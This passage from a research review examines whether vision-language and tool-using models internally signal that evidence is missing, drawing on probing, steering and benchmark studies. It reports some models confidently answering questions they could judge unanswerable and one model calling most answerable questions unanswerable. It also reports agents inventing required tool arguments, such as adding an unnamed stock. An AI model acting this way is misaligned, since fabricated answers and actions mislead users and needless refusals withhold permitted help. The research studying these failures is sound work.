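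Only the last of these is a natural place to look for an insufficiency signal. In the standard design, the encoder never receives the question. If the image comes first in the prompt, the hidden states at the image tokens don't depend on the question either, because they can't draw on later tokens. A probe at those positions could detect that a photograph is blurred, but not whether the blur hides what the question asks about.

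The evidence can also be lost inside the model. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that the connecting network can discard fine detail such as small characters, so a number that a person can read in the photograph may never reach the language model. A signal that the answer is missing would then be correct about what the language model received but wrong according to the dataset's label.

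Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for a signal of absence at individual words of the question. They assembled 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog on a meadow and a dog on a bed, and asked LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about each. They then compared the activations of single neurons in the feed-forward blocks at a word like "bed" when the image contained a bed and when it didn't. For each neuron they sorted the activations into bins and computed

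S = 1 − Σₖ √(pₖ qₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of present and absent words in bin k. S is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the middle layers, and they responded to absence in much the same way whatever the word was.

These neurons have some effect on the answer. LLaVA-1.5 got 48.0% of the questions right when the correct answer was "no". Setting 900 high-scoring neurons to zero, about 0.25% of the total, lowered this to 41.5%, and doubling their activations raised it to 50.5%. The same changes to random neurons changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Kim, Ryu and colleagues chose and tested the neurons on the same set of questions, so the effect may be smaller on other questions. The image does answer these questions, so the neurons signal a mismatch between a word and a picture, which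 is only one way evidence can be missing.

### Benchmarks that give the label away

Studying the other kinds of gap requires a dataset of them, and most existing datasets create unanswerable questions through edits. He and Chen tested whether these edits leave traces. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the text alone (the question and any answer options), and trained a small network to predict the answerability label from the last hidden state of the prompt. If a dataset tests the use of visual evidence, neither the image nor the text should be enough on its own to predict the label.

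| Test | How it creates unanswerable questions | Accuracy from text alone | Accuracy from image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all parts | See the next three rows | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| – missing option | Deletes the correct option | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| – mismatched options | Offers options that don't fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| – mismatched image | Pairs the question with an unrelated image | 50.0% | 74.7% |
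| TUBench, all parts | Various | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| – tables | Blanks out cells | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| UNK-VQA | Alters the question or the image | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | Leaves the photographs unedited | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The tables in TUBench are the clearest failure, because a detector can get nearly everything right just by finding blank cells, which are visible whatever the question asks. In the mismatched-image part of MM-UPD, the substitute images come from different sources than the originals, and the network can apparently tell the sources apart.

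The 90% for MM-UPD as a whole needs a more careful reading, because some of its questions can be judged properly from the text alone. If the question asks for a colour and the options are all animals, the text shows that no option fits, and a model that notices this is doing the task properly, though without using the image. The missing-option questions are more suspect, because a network could learn to spot the altered list of options without working out which answer is missing. UNK-VQA passes this audit, because its figures are close to those from always guessing the more common label.

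He and Chen built VAD-R as a replacement. A Qwen model wrote questions about detailed photographs, and 30,386 of them passed a first screening. He and Chen then trained a network to predict answerability from the wording alone and kept the 8,357 questions, roughly a third, on which it did worst. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 unanswerable questions among these against the photographs, and 926 passed. VAD-R combines those 926 with an equal number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, and sets aside 300 for testing. A person reviewed 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93 of the labels.

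The last check probably makes VAD-R easier than it looks. It kept only the unanswerable candidates that a vision-language model could confidently confirm, which were fewer than a quarter of them, and He and Chen didn't apply it to the answerable ones. The audit of VAD-R also used only the 300 test questions, which may be too few for a network to learn a subtle cue. In one of the dataset's questions, "What number is displayed on the distant blue billboard sign?", the word "distant" hints that the number can't be read.

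### Answering directly and judging first

He and Chen used VAD-R to compare two ways of prompting models. In direct answering, the prompt is just the question. In explicit judgement, they first ask the model whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and the model replies yes or no. They tested eight open and three closed models, and used another language model to classify each direct reply as an answer or an abstention.

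| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, answering directly | Unanswerable questions recognised, when asked to judge | Answerable questions recognised, when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

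The closed models, which also include Gemini 3.8 Flash, are their makers' smaller ones. The averages jump partly because the models are more willing to call any question unanswerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answerable questions unanswerable too, so its 98.7% is little evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart. GPT-5.4-mini shows the clearest gap between judging and acting. It got about 90% of both kinds right when asked whether they were answerable, but still answered seven in eight of the unanswerable questions when it wasn't asked to judge them.

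Counting was the worst category for direct answering. No untrained model declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions, while the Qwen models declined about two thirds of the unanswerable location questions. The scoring may partly explain the low counting results, because a reply such as "at least six" would probably count as an answer even though it is a sensible response to a partly hidden row of objects.

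Asking a model to describe the evidence before it answers helps less than asking it to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions like "What color is the car?" about images with several cars of different colours. By default, the models named a single colour in 96–100% of cases. When told to list the candidates first, four of the five still named a single colour in 49–85% of cases, often after listing several. The rate fell to 12% or less when the prompt had them inspect a marked image, judge whether exactly one candidate fitted, and only then decide.

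Joren and colleagues would arguably call these images sufficient because they show the colour of every car, just as the text about Mia gives each Mia's sport. On that view, the models have all the evidence and fail only by ignoring the ambiguity. The pattern is still the same as in VAD-R, because the information is available to the model but missing from its direct answer.

### One direction in both modes

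He and Chen then asked whether the hidden states differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model is answering directly. At each layer they took the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt and computed a difference-in-means direction d of length one, pointing from the unanswerable to the answerable average. The score of a new input is

z = (h − c) · d / σ,

where c is the midpoint between the two averages and σ is the spread of the scores in training. They computed one direction from judgement prompts and another from direct prompts.

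In Qwen2.5-VL-3B at layer 31, the judgement direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.920 on judgement prompts and 0.900 on direct prompts, where the model rarely abstains. In the 7-billion-parameter version at layer 22, the AUROCs were 0.945 and 0.940. So even when the models answer directly, their hidden states still separate the questions by answerability, along the same direction as when they are asked to judge.

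The questions share an order but may need different thresholds. He and Chen centred the direct-prompt states on those states' own midpoint before scoring them, and an overall shift wouldn't affect AUROC anyway. Changing the prompt moves the hidden states a long way. At the last layer of the 3B model, their average moved 10.3 units along the judgement direction and 91.1 units perpendicular to it. Similarly, Lavi and colleagues' direction ranked examples from new datasets reasonably well but needed a new cutoff for them.

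Since neither the wording nor the image alone predicts the label in VAD-R, the direction presumably depends on the two together. It might still signal a coming error, and the published results allow a rough check. The untrained 3B model got 30% of the 300 test questions right, counting an unanswerable question as right only if the model declined for the correct reason. It declined only 20 of the 300, so it must have answered between 70 and 90 of the 150 answerable questions correctly and made errors on the other 60 to 80. A perfect error detector would score those errors the same as the unanswerable questions, so its AUROC would be between 0.73 and 0.80, well short of 0.90. The direction is therefore unlikely to be a plain error signal, though a detector of degrees of unreliability could reach a higher AUROC, as Uyar's correctness probe did.

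He and Chen didn't intervene on the direction, so their results are evidence that the information is decodable and perhaps distinct, but not that the model uses it. They suggest, but don't test, that training which rewards giving an answer keeps the signal from affecting the reply, much as in the text models whose commit-abstain margin favored answering.

### Training the model to act on the signal

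As a remedy, He and Chen tried to make the hidden states during direct answering resemble those during judgement. They added a training penalty on the difference between the model's score z when answering directly and the original model's score when judging. Without the penalty, a model fine-tuned to write a decision (A for answerable or U for unanswerable), then an explanation and a reply, chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 76.67% of the 300 test questions. Adding the penalty raised this to 77.33%, a gain of two questions.

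They say the penalty failed because it moves the hidden state only along d, while the choice between A and U depends on the whole hidden state. The penalty is based on the gap between two scores, not on whether the model picks the right letter. It also had little to improve, because the two scores already separated the questions almost equally well. Each score is measured from its own mode's average, so matching the scores doesn't move the direct-answer states as a group any closer to abstaining.

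Their more successful method, Rep2Act, trains the decision itself. It has three additions to ordinary fine-tuning:

- A linear classifier reads the later layers at the last token of the prompt and learns to predict A or U.
- A margin penalty applies until the logit of the correct letter exceeds that of the wrong one by at least 1. With v for the logits and s = +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones, the penalty is max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)).
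- A contrastive penalty compares how probable the correct explanation and reply are after the right letter and after the wrong one. It applies until the right letter makes them sufficiently more probable, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway.

When the trained model runs, it averages the classifier's probability with the probability from the logits, inserts the letter this average favors, and generates the rest of the reply from there. The 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 86.33% of the time, up from 56.67%, and the 7B model did so 88.67% of the time, up from 59.33%. The 3B model had attempted every answerable question and now declined 13% of them. Scores on three ordinary visual tests fell by less than a point. The two penalties seem to depend on each other, because the 3B model reached 73% with neither, 78% with only one, and 86% with both.

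These gains don't depend much on reading the hidden states at run time. In the 7B model, the letter's logits alone were as accurate as the combination. The classifier alone was right on only 63% of questions despite an AUROC of 0.92, so its cutoff must have been badly placed. For comparison, He and Chen used an older method, a logistic regression on the first-token logits of the untouched 7B model. It was right on 87%. Much of the information was therefore already in the model's output, and Rep2Act mostly added practice in using it and explaining the result.

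The method works much less well on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.577 on UNK-VQA and 0.572 on TUBench, only a little better than guessing. He and Chen emphasise that on TUBench, with that benchmark's own prompts, the 3B model's F1 of 53.3 beat GPT-4o's 52.2. Both scores are below the average F1 of about 65 that a model would get by calling every question unanswerable, since about half of TUBench is unanswerable. The 3B model's accuracy is a better result, at 64.9% compared with 59.2% before training.

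### Text too blurred to read

Yao and colleagues asked "Can VLMs know when they can't see?" and studied questions about text in images and videos, such as road signs, charts and shop fronts. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes therefore detect misreading, which overlaps with insufficient evidence but differs from it, because a model can misread a legible sign.

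They compared three designs. The first joins the activations of all layers into one long input for a single probe. The second averages each head's attention to the image tokens while the model generates its answer. The third trains a separate probe on the hidden states of each layer, keeps the best five, and takes a majority vote. All three read activations at the answer tokens, so unlike He and Chen's direction, they work only after the model has answered.

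The majority vote did best overall. Averaged over four benchmarks, it was right about whether to keep or discard Qwen's answer 75.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a version of Qwen fine-tuned to judge answers. For Gemma, it was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checking whether five sampled answers agree. Qwen's answers were correct only about 43% of the time, so discarding all of them would have been right about 57% of the time. Qwen has 28 layers, and the best were usually between 15 and 20, close to layers 19 to 22, where He and Chen found answerability easiest to read in the same model.

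To find out what the probes had learned, Yao and colleagues trained them on one dataset of photographed text and tested them on altered versions of it. They covered the text with white boxes, added noise to the image, changed the question to ask about text that wasn't there, or started the model's answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure". Average accuracy was 82.5%, and the probes usually did better on the altered versions than on the original.

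Yao and colleagues take this as evidence of a general uncertainty signal. However, when a white box covers the text, nearly every answer is wrong, so a probe that discarded more answers overall would score well. The test would be more informative if it also included intact questions whose answers the probe had to keep. The phrase "I'm not sure" changes the reply without changing the evidence, so a probe that responds to it is probably detecting hesitation in part.

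The probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. When trained on one benchmark of charts, maps and web pages, the majority vote of Qwen's probes averaged 53.7% on the other three benchmarks, while checking whether sampled answers agree averaged 68.0%. Training on the broadest benchmark raised the vote to 66.8% on the others, compared with 63.1% for sampling. The attention probe generally transferred better than the vote but did worse on data like its training data.

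### Relying on the image without having enough

Researchers could also detect missing evidence by testing whether an answer depends on the image. If covering the relevant part of the image doesn't change the model's confidence, the image may not have shown the answer. Kim, Song and Lim (2026) tested this idea in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, using InstructBLIP on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, half of them unanswerable.

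They first recorded the model's answer A to question q about image I, and its confidence c in that answer. Two other vision systems then located the object in question, and the researchers painted it over with the image's average colour to get a new image I′. The sensitivity is the fall in confidence in the original answer,

s = c(A | I, q) − c(A | I′, q).

Covering the relevant object lowered confidence by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random area of the same size, so the model does rely on the right part of the image. But s separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5004.

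The locating step failed for 45% of the test questions, which were counted as having no change in confidence. These failures weaken the test but can't explain the result. If the system located objects equally often for both kinds of question, 30% of the pairs compared by the AUROC have a measured change in confidence for both questions. An AUROC of 0.70 on those pairs would still have produced about 0.56 overall.

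A model can rely on visual evidence that is insufficient, as the billboard example shows. If it answers "6" from a few smudged pixels, its confidence will fall when someone paints over them, although they never settled the number. A model can also be insensitive to evidence that is sufficient. Asked about the colour of the grass in a sunny photograph, it may say "green" with equal confidence when the grass is covered, although the original photograph showed the colour. Sensitivity tests compare the image with a worse one, so they don't measure whether the original contains what the question requires.

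Kim, Song and Lim also tried many other signals, and none worked. The model's confidence scored 0.539, the similarity between image and question, as measured by a separate matching model, scored 0.543, and probes on internal features scored 0.51–0.53. A small neural network reached 0.77 on its training questions but 0.51 on new ones.

The two studies differ in several ways, so this result may not contradict He and Chen's 0.90. InstructBLIP dates from 2023, and its language model is a version of Flan-T5 that predates nearly all the systems in He and Chen's comparison. The probes covered the question's representation and the output of the module that condenses the image for the language model, but not the language model's later hidden states, where the question and image are combined and where He and Chen found their direction.

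"Unanswerable" also covers different cases in different datasets. In Kim, Song and Lim's sample of UNK-VQA, the image lacked something important in only 23% of the unanswerable cases. The question was hard to understand in 35%, needed higher-level knowledge in 23%, and had several plausible answers in 19%. There is no reason to expect a signal for details that are too small or hidden to pick out a garbled question. This may also be why Rep2Act did so badly on UNK-VQA with a much newer model. Training a probe on UNK-VQA's own labels, using the later layers of a model like Qwen2.5-VL, would show how much of the failure comes from the dataset.

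### Steering a vision-language model to abstain

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.6 abstain by directly changing its hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, as Ferrando and colleagues did to find latents for known and unknown names. Their examples were multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one option. They made questions unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about absent objects, adding false assumptions, or removing the right answer from the options.

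They looked for latents that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and others that were more active when it correctly answered. At layer 24, a single latent separated the two groups of examples with an AUROC of 0.998. But they kept only examples the model got right, so the groups differ in the model's choice as well as in the evidence. These latents may therefore have more to do with deciding to abstain than with recognizing that the image does not show the answer.

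To steer the model, they added the directions of the top three abstention latents to the hidden states of the prompt and subtracted those of the top three answering latents. They steered more strongly when the abstention latents were already active, which was meant to limit the effect on answerable questions. On UNK-VQA, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%, a loss of about one correct answer in six. When simply instructed to decline if the image was insufficient, the model declined 93.8% of unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of answerable ones correctly.

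Steering's advantage over simply favouring the "Unanswerable" option is less clear. Hasanov and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to that option's logit. With a constant of 1, the model got 31.2% of answerable questions right and declined 43.3% of unanswerable ones, clearly worse than steering. With a constant of 2, the figures were 29.4% and 53.8%, almost the same as the 29.5% and 54.4% from stronger steering.

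Steering looked more selective on the part of MM-UPD that pairs questions with unrelated images. Hasanov and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model answered the original question and declined the mismatched one. Steering raised the share of correct pairs from 53.4% to 57.6%, while the constant lowered it to 39.6%. But that comparison seems flawed, because even a constant of 0.5 in favour of abstaining reduced correct abstention from 78.1% to 56.3%, which such a constant should not be able to do.

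The latents responded to more than one word. When Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information", steering improved the balance between answering and abstaining by about as much as before. But steering transferred better to some kinds of gap than to others. On MM-UPD's missing-option questions, it raised the share of correct pairs from 24.6% to 30.2%, while discarding low-confidence answers raised it to 41.3%. With unrelated images, steering did better than discarding low-confidence answers, at 57.6% compared with 54.9%. In a text-only test with a small Qwen model, latents from unsolvable maths problems improved abstention on other maths problems but didn't improve the overall balance on MuSiQue, where the missing piece is a paragraph.

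## Do tool-using models represent that they need more information?

Besides answering or abstaining, a model with tools can run a search, use a calculator or ask the user a question. Several research groups have looked for an internal signal that such a model needs a tool, but that need can arise in three quite different situations.

Suppose a user asks an assistant with a weather tool, "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" The assistant can't know the answer by itself, but the request contains everything it needs to call the tool. If the user only asks, "Will it rain tomorrow?", the request lacks the city, which the tool requires, so the assistant should ask for it. If the user names Lyon but the tool returns today's forecast, the assistant still doesn't have the answer and should call the tool again.

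The missing city and the wrong day's forecast are both gaps in the evidence in front of the model. A model can also be unable to do a task without a tool even when the prompt contains all the evidence, such as multiplying two very long numbers. Most of the probing research on tools is about this limitation of the model.

### Whether the model can do the task alone

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task, each at easy, medium and hard levels. The tasks cover calculations, lookups and step-by-step procedures such as tracing a program. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, and a hard one involves numbers in the trillions. An easy lookup asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks about something invented for the benchmark.

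They made six Qwen3 and Llama models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, attempt the tasks without tools. They labelled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it. They then concatenated the hidden states from all layers at the prompt's last token and trained a logistic regression on 900 tasks to predict the label. On 2,250 new tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

The probe predicts whether the model will fail. The label is close to Li and colleagues' success rate and doesn't measure missing evidence. Both 20 + 20 and the trillion-scale calculation include every number the model needs, but they usually get different labels. The questions about France and an invented entity both come without evidence, and they also usually get different labels. The label also depends on the model, as Qwen3-1.7B solved 23% of the test tasks unaided and Qwen3-32B solved 58%.

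The probe's predictions could come partly from how hard a task looks. Qwen3-14B solved 78% of the easy tasks unaided, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones. A score based only on the level would have an AUROC of about 0.78. The probe did much better, at 0.96 overall and at least 0.91 within each level. But each level mixes many kinds of task, and a probe could do well within a level by detecting the kinds that the model nearly always fails, such as decoding a cipher invented for the benchmark. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out that the probe relies on surface cues to difficulty. When they applied the probe for one Qwen model to ordinary question-answering datasets, where difficulty is less visible, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.80.

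Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe's score to choose the opening of the model's reply. If the score is below a threshold, the reply begins, "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins by stating that the model needs a tool. The model then writes the rest of the reply and may still do the opposite. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

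Results varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. But the larger Llama mostly ignored the opening sentence, and its accuracy stayed within a point of 89% at every threshold, so what the probe detected can't explain much of its gain.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. They point out that the probe still worked on the Llama models when instructions to reason about needing a tool sharply lowered the models' accuracy, from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B model. But those models did write that they intended to call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, so the drop doesn't show that they were unable to express the need. Asking a model whether it could solve the task alone also worked fairly well. At about 0.76 calls per task, basing Qwen3-4B's decisions on the probability of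 its answering "No" gave an accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter label for whether a tool was needed. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

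Models often called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed. The table gives the share of questions on which this happened. For comparison, it also gives what the share would be if the model never called a tool, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Arithmetic, actual mismatch | Arithmetic, never calling | TruthfulQA, actual mismatch | TruthfulQA, never calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
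| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 14.5% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 20.9% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 40.6% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, never calling a tool would have matched the model's needs better than its actual calls did. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calls, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to make necessary ones. Some of the mismatch is harmless, such as using a calculator on a sum that the model would have got right without it.

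Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits unbalanced labels. With TP and TN for correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the probe for need passed 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most of the models. On TruthfulQA it did so at far fewer layers and positions, mainly near the end of the prompt in the Llama models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a hard arithmetic problem looks hard because the expression is longer, whereas the wording of a factual question says little about its difficulty. If so, the arithmetic probes may partly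 be measuring the length of the expression.

The probe for calling a tool worked well on both datasets. In the middle layers, its direction partly aligned with the direction for needing a tool, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But in the late layers at the last token, where the model determines its next word, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues think this is why models don't call a tool when they need one.

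The difference between the two probes' directions may only reflect the mismatch between needing a tool and calling one. The same coefficient, calculated between these two labels, is between −0.07 and 0.23 in all eight cases. When two labels are almost unrelated across the training questions, their probes will tend to have almost unrelated directions, whatever the mechanism. A causal test would push the hidden state along the direction for need and measure whether tool calls increase.

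The probe for need contains usable information in at least one of the two models tested. Forcing a tool call when the probe predicted a need, and blocking it otherwise, reduced the mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, where never calling would leave it near 41%. In Qwen3-8B the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but never calling would already lower it to about 14%.

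### Labels that come closer to the evidence

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, labelled requests by what they demand instead of by whether a particular model fails. One of their labels, "source", records whether answering requires outside information. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted it correctly for 97% of new requests. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory search, but the question already gives the number of cables. On these requests, the probes were 20 to 24 points more accurate than the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings, so they weren't just picking up words like "current".

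But the "source" label is the same for a fact stated in the request and a fact the model has memorised, since neither requires a search. The passage about Lise Meitner's birth and the large model's memory of Vienna would both make the information "available", so a probe trained on this label can't distinguish sufficient evidence from parametric knowledge.

An agent acts in several steps, and what it needs can change after each result. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict the need for a tool at each step of recorded tasks, using GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the hidden states of the last 32 tokens before each action and used sparse autoencoders to convert them into features a person can inspect. A linear probe on the original hidden states predicted better, but they preferred the features because an auditor can look up what triggered a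 warning.

Their probe has access to the results gathered so far, so it might detect that these are insufficient, but its training label comes from the next action in the reference solution. A step with no tool call could mean that the agent had enough information to answer, or that it had to ask the user for a detail. A probe trained on this label could learn what usually comes next in such tasks without detecting whether the results answer the question. Tatsat and Shater also set important features to zero, but only in the probe's input, not inside the running model. As they acknowledge, this shows which features the probe relies on, not which ones drive the agent's decision.

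### When the user leaves out a detail

Models rarely ask for missing details. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information. Models from 8 billion parameters up to the leading commercial systems asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did no better. Answering without asking is sometimes reasonable, because a sensible reply to "recommend a laptop" can cover several budgets.

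When a tool call is missing a required argument, such as the city for a weather tool, the model has to ask for it or make it up. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The model adds Apple's stock. The user then names Zeta Corp, and the watchlist ends up with both stocks.

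Some models invent arguments much more often than others. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested models on real online services, one of which accepts twenty parameters. One of these is a pagination cursor, a code that marks where the next page of results begins and that a model can't guess. Two models filled in a parameter of this kind in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did in 72 calls. One model filled every field with an asterisk, a wildcard that the service's documentation doesn't mention.

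Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) had models judge whether questions were ambiguous and then answer the same questions. They recognised ambiguity much more readily than they asked for clarification. Adding retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask or to indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Models may treat having some evidence as a reason to answer, even when it doesn't clarify the question.

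*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that receiving the information they request would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal of a task is unclear. Agents did 12.5 points worse when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but with the requested information they would do 5 points better. The estimated benefit was much smaller for unstated constraints. The information would mostly help agents comply with those constraints and would hardly change how often they complete the task.

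### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

To ask a useful question, a model must also identify what is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems in which the missing facts are known exactly. Suppose the model must identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, so it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. If it asks in that order, it needs one answer to identify a shark and all three to identify a penguin. The number of facts needed in the worst case, three here, is called k.

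The models answered that nothing was missing for only 0.6% of incomplete logic problems. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the correct number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it.

The models were worse at identifying which facts were missing. No model chose the exact set more than 40% of the time when k was 2, or more than 20% when k was 3, and telling them the value of k helped only a little. The 0.6% figure is not evidence of good detection, because every problem in this test had something missing, and a model that always reported a gap would have done even better.

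When a model's first question missed the needed facts, the model was more likely to recover if its written reasoning had already mentioned some of them. General awareness in the reasoning that information was missing made almost no difference once Huang and colleagues controlled for other factors. A signal in the activations that only indicates a gap would therefore probably do little to improve a model's questions. The activations would also have to represent which fact is missing. Huang and colleagues suggest examining internal states as future work.

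Searches of the literature found no probe trained on a model's hidden states to detect whether a request lacks a detail that a tool call requires. The nearest work is on detecting ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained a logistic regression to detect ambiguous questions and found that its accuracy depended on a small set of neurons. *AmbiSteer* (2026) uses a similar probe on images and questions to decide when to steer a model towards asking for clarification. But a request can be unambiguous and still lack a required detail. For example, "Will it rain tomorrow?" has one clear meaning but doesn't name the city a weather tool would need.

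*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) left 15 requests unchanged but deleted the tool each one called for from the list in the prompt. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters then named a different tool from the list for 10 to 13 of the requests. Their hidden states at the last token also changed, and the new states predicted the substitute better than the earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the late-layer hidden state predicted nine of 13 substitutes after the deletion, compared with one before it. The hidden states therefore reflect which tools are available as well as what the user wants, but this doesn't show that they represent the right tool as missing.

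Suitable data for testing missing arguments already exists. *StateAlign* (2026), a method for training tool-using models, includes instructions for rewriting a user's message to remove one value the tool needs. The rewritten message must keep every other detail and sound as if the user forgot the value, with no hint that anything is missing. For example, a request for tomorrow's weather in Lyon would become a request for tomorrow's weather. A probe that distinguished the original messages from the rewritten ones would be much better evidence of an insufficiency signal than one that distinguishes easy sums from hard ones, although it might also learn that the rewritten messages are slightly shorter or mention fewer names.

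### When the results don't settle the question

Search agents can stop too early or too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of cases. *AgentHop* (2026), which has agents answer questions by reading scientific papers, found that models differ in when they stop. On questions with one decisive paper, GPT-5.3 codex answered immediately after reaching that paper 47% of the time, while Gemini-3 Flash and several other models kept reading 61–89% of the time. These habits could come from a fixed style of working as easily as from a judgement about the evidence.

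Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated the judgement that search results are useless from the decision to stop searching. They gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search engine covering the ten paragraphs that come with each question. An agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. In some runs the search engine failed, and each search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The failure lasted the whole run, ended after one to three results, or began only at the third result. Always giving up early and never giving up would therefore both be bad policies.

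After each result, they made a copy of the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original agent never saw this exchange, so it couldn't affect the search. When the search engine was failing, every model whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time. When they first found a paragraph with supporting facts, most of the models called it useful 77–98% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. One model called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

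Most of the agents kept searching despite these judgements. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on one of 292 questions, and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on one of 284. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right, presumably from memory.

To find out what stopping depends on, they compared decisions at the same step of a search:

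Δ = P(answer, if all results so far seemed useless) − P(answer, if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful).

Δ is positive if an agent gives up because useless results are piling up, and zero if it stops only because time has passed. The table gives Δ for the four open models. In the last column, the researchers' software made the agent answer after five useless results in a row, which guarantees a positive Δ.

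| Model | No help | Told its budget of actions | Shown its count of useless results | Forced to stop after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | – | +0.33 |

Telling the three smaller models their budget mostly made them answer on the last action. Doubling the budget to sixteen actions moved all three models' answers to the new deadline and did not improve their accuracy when the search engine was failing. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence without help, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the forced rule would have stopped it.

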